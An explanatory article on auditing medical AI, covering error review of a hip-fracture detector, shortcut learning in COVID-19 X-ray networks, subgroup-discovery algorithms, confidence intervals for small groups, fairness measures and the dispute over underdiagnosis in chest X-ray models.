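A rate of 50% based on six hips is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 19% to 81%. The team also found the group by looking at the errors, which exaggerates such differences. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that they wanted to discover possible dangers and were not trying to prove a statistical effect. That is reasonable for a first look, but the audit covered only the ten errors in the reader study. At the error rates they report for the full set of 4,577 test images, the network would have made about 70. Checking the other 60 or so for abnormal bones would have taken little effort and helped to show whether the pattern held.

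Another of the network's errors was missing a fracture so badly displaced that a doctor would probably have caught it. The subgroup results did not reveal this error, since the network's AUC rounded to 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. A fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still get no alert because its score is below the threshold. Reviewing individual cases can therefore find errors that a table of AUCs does not show.

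The team also used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. The output seemed to depend mainly on the inner edge of the bone, along a curve that radiologists also check. A visible break on the outer edge often appeared not to affect the output, even when the network's answer was right. In the badly displaced fracture, the broken pieces happened to form a smooth curve on the inner side, which might have caused the network's error. The team stressed that little can be concluded from one case.

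In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said that these risks "were only detected via audit". That seems right for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture. But the loss of sensitivity at Stanford, which would have affected far more patients, was found through an ordinary test at a second hospital.

### Trying to make the system fail

Error review can suggest why a system failed but cannot easily confirm it. To test a suspected cause, the auditor can use adversarial testing, which means deliberately changing the input and checking whether the output changes. The name comes from computer security, where an attacker makes the change. In medicine, the aim is usually to learn how the output would have differed if one detail had been different, as when the researchers photographed the same moles with and without ink.

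The best-known example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the networks had instead learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from. Often all the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from one collection and all the others came from another, so a network could score well by doing so. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding". The usual statistical corrections don't work because the disease and the source of the image coincide perfectly.

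University of Washington researchers built networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in the same way as the published ones. They made and audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, because training involves some randomness and a single network might have been a fluke. The university's Allen School (2021) reports that accuracy stayed high on held-out images from the original collection but fell by half on images from elsewhere. Training on a second, supposedly safer collection, drawn from a single region, led to a similar drop.

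The researchers used saliency maps and generative networks to find out what the networks had learned. Generative networks can redraw an X-ray so that it resembles those in the other group, and the parts that change suggest what distinguishes the groups. Both methods highlighted details such as the letters marking the left or right side of the film and the way patients held their shoulders. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that these features could mislead the model.

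DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although at least one had reached several hospitals, possibly just for research. The study is most useful to auditors for the order of its tests. The fall in accuracy showed that something was wrong, the maps indicated a possible cause, and altered images could then test whether that was the cause. A hospital with access only to the finished product can do a simple version of the image test by covering the side marker on 50 X-rays and running them again.

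### Searching for failing groups by computer

A radiologist can review ten errors in an afternoon. A system that monitors every patient in five hospitals may make thousands, and the patients it fails may share a combination of traits that nobody would think to check. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, developed an algorithm for this problem, called AFISP. They tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care, using records of 60,998 hospital stays. It works as follows:

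1. The evaluator chooses the traits that may define a group. Here there were 91, including age, sex, the size of the hospital and more than 80 illnesses.
2. The algorithm finds the part of the data on which the model does worst. The evaluator sets its size, for example 20% of patients, then 10%, then 5%.
3. The evaluator decides on the lowest acceptable performance and takes the largest part that falls below it.
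4. A second algorithm looks for short rules, such as "has sepsis and anaemia", that distinguish the patients in this part from everyone else. Each rule can combine up to three traits.
5. Statistical tests discard the groups whose results are not clearly worse than the minimum.

The second step solves an optimisation problem. If W stands for the chosen traits and α for the share of patients, the algorithm looks for the set S of trait combinations that gives

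max E[loss | W ∈ S], subject to P(W ∈ S) = α

The loss measures how wrong a prediction was, so the formula selects the patients whose traits are associated with the largest average error. Choosing the patients with the worst individual predictions instead would also include many whose predictions were wrong only by chance.

The model's AUC was 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 in the 5% for whom it performed worst. Subbaswamy and colleagues set the minimum acceptable AUC at 0.944, which a simpler model had achieved, and the model's AUC in the worst 10% was below that. The algorithm extracted 13 groups from this 10%. The model did worst on a group of 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, where its AUC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than one trait, so checking one trait at a time would have missed them.

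An AUC of 0.81 could occur even if the model had learned nothing false about these patients, because most of them were seriously ill, and it is harder to rank people by risk when nearly all of them are at high risk. But when the researchers added training data from the group with the lowest AUC, that group's AUC improved considerably, which suggests that a shortage of examples caused much of the gap.

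AFISP can miss weak groups. In a simulation with one planted weak group, it found the group in 83.4% of runs, while SliceFinder, a rival program that tests every possible pair of traits, found it in 94.6%. On the real data, however, SliceFinder returned 748 groups, many of which contained largely the same patients, and somebody would have had to read them all. It also becomes very slow as the number of traits grows. For a hospital with one analyst, AFISP's 13 groups are probably more useful than SliceFinder's 748. Neither program can find a group that is absent from the data or one whose defining trait nobody recorded.

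Relying on patient records is a serious limitation for X-rays, since chest drains and old fractures are often visible in the image but absent from the record. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) had a computer group images by the similarity of features extracted by a neural network. They tested a model for detecting an enlarged heart on 22,281 chest X-rays. Across 17 conventional groups, such as men, women and patients over 60, accuracy ranged from 80% to 95%. Across the 15 groups the computer found, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%.

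Part of this contrast comes from the method, which also uses the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had called nearly every heart enlarged, which almost guarantees high sensitivity and low specificity. The group's AUC was also poor, at 0.67, so the finding is not only an artefact. It is harder to work out what the images in a group have in common. Bissoto and colleagues could link many groups to the angle of the X-ray or to devices such as pacemakers, but they had to describe others as "unknown". Two groups with the same description, "support devices, unknown", differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

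With real data, nobody knows which failing groups a program should find, so Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested their method on classifiers trained to have known faults. In one experiment, they taught a classifier to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. Their method picked ten images as typical of the failing group, and on average up to 64% of these had a device, compared with 47% of all the misclassified images. It also correctly suggested words such as "tube" and "line" from the written reports. It did worst when the fault came from wrong labels in the training data, where only three of seven versions beat the simple baseline. A radiologist still has to examine the images that such programs flag.

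### Deciding what to do

Finally, the auditor weighs the findings against the intended use and chooses a response. Six abnormal hips were too few to justify retraining the network. According to Liu and colleagues, the audit recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed a failure mode, the developers could change the intended use to exclude them. The recommendation is oddly narrow, because two of the three errors in abnormal hips were missed fractures, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

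Excluding a group works only if staff can recognise its members before the system reads their images. A radiographer could probably spot a severely deformed hip, but nobody could exclude "subtle fractures", since finding them is the system's job. Liu and colleagues also worry that repeatedly excluding the same patients could create a two-tier health service. If the alerts speed up surgery, for example, patients excluded because they have Paget's disease would still wait as long as before.

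Extra human checks are enough only if people catch the model's errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, so that auditors can sort the cases by whether the model alone, the clinician alone, or both were wrong. Of two models that are each 90% accurate, one may fail on the cases that clinicians also miss, while the other catches the clinicians' mistakes. For the hip-fracture detector, sorting the cases this way would show whether a radiologist's second look would protect patients with abnormal bones. The hospital would then repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model.

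A hospital can also agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which it will switch the system off. This is easier than arguing once staff depend on the software. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report near misses, since another hospital using the same system may not have the same safeguards.

### Weak points of the method

Much of an audit depends on the judgement of one or two people. Another radiologist might have given the risks different scores or seen a different pattern in the ten errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA has reproducibility problems and can miss risks. Having a second auditor work independently would show how much the results depend on the auditor, but it would also double the work.

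Failure-case analysis takes considerable work. The Adelaide team had to search 400 images for six abnormal hips to calculate one error rate, and a rarer condition might require thousands. In a 2021 thesis, Oakden-Rayner accepts that labelling and auditing are time-consuming but calls them the only reliable methods available at the time. Newer statistical methods may reduce this work. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets auditors choose which cases to check next based on what they have found, and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a trial on a language model that extracted patients' social circumstances from clinical notes, the auditors started with 20 random notes and checked at most 400, though some audits ended without a clear answer.

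Researchers disagree about tools meant to explain a network's decisions. Lee, who led the COVID-19 study, considers them essential for using these models safely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that saliency maps have known failings. A map can show that the network responded to the edge of a bone, but not whether that edge made it more likely to predict a fracture or a healthy hip. The COVID-19 study suggests a sensible compromise of using the maps to generate ideas and then testing those ideas by changing the image.

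Companies rarely let outsiders see the inner workings of their models. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the outputs, and recent experiments support them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model with only this access found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. But it also listed about ten problems per run, and even more when the model had no planted flaw, so someone would have had to check many false leads. The test covered 24 flawed models built on data from a single stroke trial. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) likewise found that a language model could complete a routine audit without the vendor's file, and that a few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The audit still depends on which outputs the company shows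 the hospital. If the hip-fracture detector had displayed only "fracture" or "no fracture", staff at Stanford could have counted the missed fractures but could not have discovered that a lower threshold would catch most of them.

There is also no agreement on who should do the audit. Developers understand the system but have reasons to want a good result. Hospital staff know the patients, but few have the statistical and computing skills, which medical schools do not teach together. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly, although Liu and colleagues say that suitably trained clinicians are rare. In the Adelaide study, Oakden-Rayner both helped develop the network and carried out the audit. The team published several unflattering results, so insiders can be candid, but readers cannot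 know what an independent auditor would have added.

### What to put in the paper

The full audit report contains every document, test and decision, which is far too much for a journal article. A reader of the article mainly needs enough to judge whether the same failures could happen to other patients. The hip-fracture study supplies most of it:

| What to report | Hip-fracture study |
|---|---|
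| The system, its exclusions and its threshold | 172-layer network, no hips with metal implants, threshold 0.62 |
| How the team found the errors | Compared outputs with X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records |
| Each type of error, with the number of patients at risk | 9 of 200 fractures missed, 1 false alarm among 200 other hips |
| What the errors had in common | 3 errors in 6 hips with abnormal bones or joints |
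| Errors that fit no pattern | 1 missed fracture with obvious displacement |
| Groups checked, including those without a problem | Age, sex, and location and displacement of the fracture, but not ethnicity |
| What should happen next | Monitor deformed hips and perhaps exclude them; set a new threshold at each hospital |

The numbers need particular care. The published article gives the errors as "nine false negatives and one false negative", and readers have to infer from the specificity that the last one was a false positive. "Half of the errors involved portable images" would also be useless without the number of portable images the system read correctly.

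Authors should say which groups they chose in advance and which they noticed only after looking at the errors, because findings about the second kind need confirmation in new patients. Describing failure modes in terms that other researchers can search for also helps. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a plan for systematically reviewing randomised trials to collect the situations most likely to cause errors in each clinical task. If several fracture detectors made errors in patients with Paget's disease, the developers of the next one would know to test it on such patients, but the reviewers can only discover this pattern if each paper names the disease.

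Images of the failures are worth including where privacy rules allow. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues printed images of the missed fractures in an appendix, so another radiologist can look at them and disagree about what went wrong. They could not share the full set of X-rays, but they offered other researchers the model and the doctors' readings.

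## How far subgroup results can be trusted

The 50% error rate in the hip-fracture audit came from six hips. Most subgroup results include more patients, but they are still less reliable than the overall figure. Each group is smaller than the whole study, and its patients may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the system.

### Choosing the groups

The easiest groups to test are those defined by the patient characteristics that most medical papers list in a table near the start, such as age, sex, ethnicity and hospital. In the audit paper, Liu and colleagues cite a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which Ting and colleagues tested on ten sets of patients. Specificity ranged from 73.3% in two Singapore studies to 92.2% at an eye hospital, and the confidence intervals were far apart. Sensitivity was 98.7% in Guangdong and 94.4% in Beijing,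 but the Beijing interval ran from 72.7% to 99.9%, so chance could easily explain that difference.

The clinical task may suggest other groups to check. Steroid cream treats non-infectious skin lesions but often makes infectious ones worse, so anyone testing software that diagnoses skin lesions should check how it does on each type. Even for a familiar trait such as age, investigators have to decide whether "older" means over 60 or over 75. Barocas, Krones and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that such choices influence the results, and they want researchers to document them.

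Investigators can name all these groups before they see any results. They can't do that when they find a group by looking at the errors, as happened with the abnormal hips. They then find the pattern and appear to confirm it in the same patients. Suppose a system misses 10% of collapsed lungs at random, and someone sorts 600 cases into 20 groups of 30. There is a 78% chance that at least one group will have six or more misses, at least double the true rate. An investigator who noticed that group could easily invent a reason for it.

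Testing the model on new patients can separate the two explanations. A miss rate that was high by chance would probably fall back towards 10%, whereas a real failure mode would persist. Liu and colleagues regard subgroup results as a way to find patients who may be at high risk, and want researchers to confirm those results in a large enough sample. A team with no new patients can split its data at the start, search for weak groups in one part and test them in the other, but each part will then have fewer patients.

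### What small numbers can show

Two groups can have the same sensitivity and very different amounts of evidence behind it.

| Patients with the condition | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 74% to 97% |

These are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

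A simpler formula, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). For 27 out of 30, it gives 79% to 101%, even though a proportion can't exceed 100%. Wald intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95% Wald intervals for a subgroup measure contained the true value 95.6% of the time in groups of 200, but 91.4% in groups of 10.

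Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the study's own patients and recalculates the result each time. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used 1,000 such samples to judge whether a model that predicts deaths really did better in some groups than in others. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the method is unreliable in extremely small groups. For example, if a system made no errors in a group of eight, every sample drawn from those eight will also contain no errors, so the interval will have zero width.

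A subgroup with no observed errors may still have a true error rate well above zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 30 cases is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so seeing no errors in 30 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly one in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

The reliability of a sensitivity estimate for a subgroup depends on how many patients in the group have the condition. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined rare findings in a test set of 1,500 chest X-rays. The five rarest had 3 to 19 positive cases each, 56 in total, so splitting them by sex or age leaves very few in each group. Several images of one patient also provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) therefore used a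 bootstrap that resampled patients, with all their X-rays, instead of single images.

A study with small subgroups may provide no useful evidence about fairness. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) measured how well models read heart ultrasounds. For one model, the interval for balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 21 percentage points wide for white patients. For the other groups, it was between 67 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible value.

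Comparing two groups takes even more patients, because both figures are uncertain. In the earlier example, the X-ray system caught 55 of 60 collapsed lungs in men and 35 of 40 in women, a gap of 4 points. An interval for the gap, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 8 points in women's favour to 19 points in men's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity, a study would need about 200 people with the condition in each group. If 5% of patients have the condition, each group would need about 4,000 patients.

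### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% significance level, each subgroup test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no real difference exists. Across 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice, subgroups overlap (some women are also over 60, for example), so the tests aren't independent and the exact figure varies, but the chance of a false alarm still rises with the number of tests.

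The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a study declares real.

Both corrections make real failures harder to detect. That is reasonable when a paper claims that a system is worse for Black patients. It is less reasonable when a hospital is deciding which groups to check next, because a false alarm creates some extra work while a missed failure could kill a patient. Authors can serve both purposes by stating how many groups they tested and giving all the results.

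### Gaps without a faulty model

Even with unlimited data, a gap between groups may not come from a defect in the model. For example, suppose a model's risk estimates are always correct and it raises an alert at 50% or more. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk of disease and the other half have a 90% risk. In group B, the risks are 40% for half the patients and 60% for the rest, perhaps because other lung diseases make their X-rays harder to interpret. Half of each group has the disease. The model catches 90% of the sick patients in group A but only 60% of those in group B, even though nobody could estimate the risks better from the same X-rays.

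Patients in group B still face more missed diagnoses, so the gap matters to them. Retraining the model on more of the same images wouldn't help, but an additional test such as a CT scan might.

A performance gap between groups may also have little to do with the trait that defines them. Bissoto and colleagues note that differences between men and women in chest X-ray studies often come from other factors, such as tubes and other devices in the image. Their own heart model had nearly the same AUC for Black and white patients (0.86 and 0.85), but its sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for white patients, and its specificity was 89% and 94%. One threshold can therefore produce different mixes of errors in two groups even when the model ranks patients about equally well within each.

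### Equal scores and unequal care

TRIPOD+AI, in the glossary by Collins and colleagues, defines fairness as a property of models that do not discriminate against people because of attributes such as age, ethnicity, sex or socioeconomic status. It does not name a measure. Researchers use several, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. Here is a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, one in which 20% of patients have the disease and one in which 5% do:

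| Fairness measure | What should be equal | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 90% | 90% and 90% |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive results that are right | 69% | 32% |
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | 26% | 14% |

Out of 1,000 patients in the group with more disease, the system correctly flags 180 of the 200 sick patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 others. In the group with less disease, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95. The share of positive results that are right, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the prevalence π:

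PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

If a system has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but the disease is more common in one of them, its positive predictive value must differ between the groups, unless it never raises a false alarm or never detects a case. Retraining cannot change this. A hospital therefore has to decide whether unequal predictive values or unequal error rates would hurt its patients more. False positives may matter most for an alert that leads straight to surgery, while missed disease matters more for software that sends apparently healthy people home.

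Equal scores can also come from making one group's care worse. A developer could equalize two groups' scores by adding random errors to the results of the group that was doing better, without improving the other group's results.

### Biased labels and selective samples

All these measures compare the model's output with the recorded diagnosis, which may be biased. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have a disease, but doctors recorded it in only 80. A model that finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, while one that has learned to miss the same 20 women the doctors missed will appear perfect.

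The label a model is tested against can be wrong for a whole population. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that was meant to identify people who needed more care. Its developers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had historically received too few resources, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If its developers had tested it only against costs, it could have looked accurate for everyone.

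Bias can also come from who gets into the study. Suppose a system catches 95% of large lung collapses and 60% of small ones, and the two sizes are equally common. Its sensitivity will be 77.5% in a group where every patient gets an X-ray. In a group with poor access to care, where only people with large collapses reach the hospital, its sensitivity will be 95%, so the system will seem to work better for that group.

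### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best-known argument about these problems began with Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined, which came to 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray report mentioned none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group as:

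P(network predicts "no finding" | a disease is on record, patient is in the group)

In the collection from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. But in the collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think small numbers and the unusual patients of a research hospital may partly explain this.

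The researchers also considered whether the networks were simply less accurate for some groups. If these were random errors, the networks would have labelled more sick patients healthy and more healthy patients sick in those groups. But the groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. The researchers concluded that the networks were selectively labelling these patients healthy, and might be amplifying a bias that already existed among doctors.

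Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not support a conclusion about the cause. The 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one threshold for everybody, although the groups differed in age and in how often they were healthy. In the Stanford collection, for instance, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. With such differences, a single threshold is likely to produce more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in the healthier group, the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective bias.

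Their other main objection was that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test data, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. As in the example of the 100 women, a biased model might then look fair, or a fair one biased. The gaps can be read as underdiagnosis by the networks only if the test labels are mostly right. But then the training labels must be mostly right too, and the networks could not have learned the bias from them.

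The labels also contained ordinary mistakes, because software had extracted them from the written reports. An earlier paper from the same research group, *CheXclusion* (2020), called such labels "silver" at best. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a check against radiologists in which the software scored only 0.76 for "no finding" on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Even mistakes that are equally common in every group can create a gap between groups. Suppose the software wrongly records a disease in 20% of healthy people and makes no other mistakes. In a group where 20% are healthy, 4.8% of the people recorded as having a disease will actually be healthy, compared with 1.7% in a group where 8% are healthy. A perfect network would call those people healthy and so appear to underdiagnose the healthier group almost three times as often as the other.

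Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued in a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that the study should have allowed for other differences between the groups. Lee (2022) reported in *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange, that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the automatic labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use.

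The critics' argument about causes is more convincing, and the cause matters because the remedies differ. Developers can deal with a difference in prevalence by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data, but if doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, somebody has to label the images again. The original finding is still a useful warning. The underdiagnosis rate covers only people with a disease on record, so it doesn't directly include cases the doctors missed. If most of those records were right, a hospital using these networks with that threshold would have sent more sick young people to the back of the queue, whatever the reason.

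The size of the gaps is less certain than the original graphs suggest. The confidence intervals in those graphs came from five training runs, all tested on the same images, so they show how much the results vary between runs but not how much they would vary with different patients.

Later studies have found similar gaps without settling the cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model on the Boston collection and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so the objection about thresholds applies too. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) tried to avoid that problem by resampling the test set so that differences in group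 size and prevalence would not distort the comparison.

Subgroup results also depend on the choice of measure. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network did better on X-rays of men in all three collections where results were compared by sex. One was the NIH collection, in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found more underdiagnosis among men. Both results could be correct, because the newer study averaged several measures over six diseases.

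*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists were not noticeably less certain about any one group in the Stanford collection, and concluded that label noise probably wasn't a major cause of the gaps. This doesn't rule out systematic underdiagnosis, because radiologists who all overlook the same sign of disease may be quite certain of their diagnoses.

### Finding out what lies behind a gap

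Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, turned the point about causes into a method. They worked out mathematically what would happen to the best possible model under different assumptions about how groups differ. In none of the cases they studied did being the best possible model guarantee equal performance. What would explain a gap depends on the kind of difference:

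| How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|
| Different mix of patients, but the same image means the same risk | The mix of images |
| Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same | The share of patients with the disease, if the model does not use group membership |
| The disease looks different in each group | Neither of these alone |

To test whether a suspected factor explains a subgroup's different result, an investigator reweights the whole study population to match the subgroup on that factor, then compares the two results. The earlier X-ray system caught 95% of collapsed lungs on fixed machines and 50% on portable ones. If these rates are the same for men and women, but 10% of the men's cases and 30% of the women's are on portable images, sensitivity is 90.5% for men and 81.5% for women. With equal numbers of male and female cases, it is 86% overall. When the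 investigator reweights everyone's results so that 30% of the cases are portable, the overall figure also becomes 81.5%, so the machines explain the gap between the women's result and the overall one.

The hospital can use that result to decide where to look, but it can't conclude that the system is free of fault. The system still misses more collapsed lungs in women, and the developers may have caused the problem by training it on too few portable images. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a badly fitted model from a task inherently harder in one group. They recommend using it alongside ordinary subgroup results and choosing the factor based on knowledge of the medical problem.

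Reweighting may also fail when the sample is biased. If both a patient's diagnosis and their group affect whether they enter the study, a model that is ideal for the study's patients may give the wrong risks for everyone else, and this error cannot be detected from the study's own data. Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on American census surveys about income and health insurance. It has not yet been shown to be useful in hospital data, where labels are less reliable than answers about income.

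### Patients whose group is unknown

Researchers can compare subgroups only when the data record which patients belong to them. The Boston hospital's collection includes race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had to exclude about 100,000 X-rays from those comparisons. Their results by race therefore describe unusually sick patients and may not apply to people who went home from the emergency department. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* could not test race or insurance at all in one of its datasets.

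Alderman and colleagues point out that records are more likely to be incomplete or wrong for underserved patients. Small groups may also be merged into a category such as "other", and researchers sometimes remove people who fit none of the main categories. Dropping everyone with a missing entry can remove the patients for whom the comparison matters most, so a simple precaution is to report "not recorded" as its own group. If the system catches 90% of collapsed lungs in patients of known ethnicity and 70% in the rest, readers will at least know that the 90% figure leaves out a group with worse results.

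Alderman and colleagues wrote the STANDING Together recommendations (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability) to improve the data themselves. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed between 2021 and 2023, through surveys, interviews, a public consultation and a two-day meeting. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are about documenting health datasets, including providing a plain-language summary, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). The other 11 are about using the data.

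The recommendations add an idea that the reporting guidelines mostly lack, "contextualised groups of interest". These are people who share a trait with a known or suspected link to worse health outcomes in the setting where the system will be used. For the collapsed-lung detector, a team might choose patients who often have portable X-rays, or older women if it had reason to expect problems in that group. This gives authors a better basis for choosing the "key" subgroups under TRIPOD+AI than the columns that happen to be in the dataset.

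Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. They also ask readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation, since no dataset is free of flaws. With better documentation, a developer would know that the ethnicity of 100,000 past patients is missing before building a product on the data, though the documentation won't fill in the missing information.

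### Reporting a group that is too small

An important group will sometimes be too small for any firm conclusion. Authors should still report it, with the raw counts and an interval. An entry for a hip-fracture detector might read:

"The system detected 11 of 12 fractures in patients with Paget's disease (92%; 95% confidence interval 65% to 99%). We chose this group before testing. The study is too small to show whether the system misses more fractures in these patients than in others."

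Writing "we found no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading, because a study with 12 fractures could hardly have found one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead omitted results for groups of 15 or fewer. That prevents readers from overinterpreting a chance result, but it also withholds the counts others would need to combine studies. If three similar studies each had 30 cases and the system caught 27, 24 and 26 of them, the combined sensitivity would be 86%, with an interval of 77% to 91%. Studies may still need to withhold a count so small that it could identify a patient.

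*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* suggests shrinkage, which moves a small group's estimate towards the average of all the groups. This produces fewer extreme results, but it can also make a real problem in a group look smaller than it is. Authors who use shrinkage should therefore also report the unadjusted estimate.

Hospitals have to act on these results before more data are available. For patients with Paget's disease, the sensible course is to treat the system as untested and have a radiologist read their X-rays as before, while recording the system's output. The interval will still be wide after 12 more fractures, but several hospitals keeping the same record could narrow it within a few years.

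## Whether published studies report their failures

The two main reviews of randomised trials of medical AI seem to contradict each other on how often the trials report the system's errors. One found no error analysis in 93% of trials, while the other found that 77% satisfied the CONSORT-AI item on error analysis. Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers scored the trials. Two later reviews found rates far below 77%.

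### The two reviews

Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, searched seven databases for trials published up to 15 October 2021. They found 41, with a median of 294 participants. Two reviewers separately scored each trial on 11 CONSORT-AI items, and a third settled disagreements. No trial met all 11 items, and only 13 met eight or more. Thirty-eight trials did not analyse errors. The three that did tested a tool for adjusting insulin doses, an app for people with heart failure, and software that estimates skeletal age.

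In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) excluded trials submitted before the guideline was published in September 2020, because their authors could not have used it. Their search in September 2022 found 65 trials, which they scored on all 51 items, 14 about AI and 37 from the general CONSORT list of 2010. Median concordance was 90% overall and 86% on the AI items alone. Fifty of the 65 trials (77%) complied with item 19, on error analysis.

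In the same paper's discussion, however, Martindale and colleagues write that relatively few trials reported item 19, and that exploring AI errors "remains non-standard practice". Their *Author Correction* (2024) concerned two names missing from the author list, not the figures.

### How both figures can be right

The gap is partly due to timing. Of the 41 trials in the earlier review, 25 were published before 2021, too early for most of them to have followed a guideline that appeared in September 2020.

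But the two reviews also disagree about one trial. In 2021, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a Chinese trial of software that looks for stomach tumours during endoscopy. Plana and colleagues list it among the 38 trials without an error analysis, while Martindale and colleagues list it as one of only two with 100% concordance.

Both verdicts are possible because item 19 requires an error analysis only "where applicable" and lets researchers give a reason for not doing one. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, whereas Plana and colleagues describe no such allowance. The 77% therefore includes trials that analysed their errors, trials that explained why they had not, and trials to which the reviewers thought the item didn't apply. The published table doesn't separate these three groups.

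The effect can be large. Suppose that 10 of the 65 trials had analysed their errors, the item did not apply to 40, and the other 15 ignored it:

| Way of counting | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Not applicable" counts as met | 50 of 65 | 77% |
| "Not applicable" trials left out | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Only an actual analysis counts | 10 of 65 | 15% |

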